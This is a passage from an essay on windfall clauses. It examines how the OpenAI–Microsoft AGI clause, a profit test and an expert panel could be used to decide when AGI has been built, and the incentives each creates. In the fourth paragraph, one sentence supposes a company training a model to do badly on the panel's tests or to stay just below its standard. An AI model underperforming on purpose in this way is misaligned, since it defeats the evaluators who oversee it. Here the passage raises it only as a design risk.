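The drafters could ask experts to decide whether a company had built something extraordinary, instead of relying on a statistic. The AGI clause in OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft, which limited Microsoft's commercial rights to technology short of AGI, was a version of this. OpenAI described AGI loosely as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and its own board would decide when it had built one. OpenAI had a reason to announce AGI early, because that would put its best technology outside Microsoft's commercial rights.

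The $100 billion profit test that the companies reportedly agreed in 2023 made an early announcement harder. It shifted the argument from intelligence to money, but it depended on how much a system was capable of earning, which nobody could look up and honest experts could disagree about. The figure was also low by the standards of a windfall clause. The company in the running example would earn that much in about twelve days.

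In a new agreement in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI and Microsoft gave the expert panel the job of confirming AGI but made its verdict less important. Fortune reports that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models the panel verified as AGI. Microsoft also supported OpenAI's restructuring in the agreement, so the AGI test was part of a much larger bargain. In April 2026, the companies dropped the test from their payment terms.

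A signatory to a windfall clause would gain by never declaring AGI, whereas OpenAI could gain by declaring it too soon. A panel that could only confirm a signatory's announcement would be useless to a distributor, because the signatory could keep its best model private and announce nothing. The panel would need the right to open its own inquiries and test unreleased models. Even then, the signatory could train a model to do badly on the tests or keep it just below the panel's standard.

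The experts would also be judging whether a company had built AGI, which is a poor guide to how much it earns. A company can build AGI and earn very little from it if rivals have built it too, or earn $3 trillion from systems that no panel would call AGI. Mistakes would do less harm if the ruling released shares that the company had already handed to the distributor. Shares in a company that earned little would not be worth much anyway, and if the experts ruled a few years late on a company that earned a fortune, the distributor would still own its shares.
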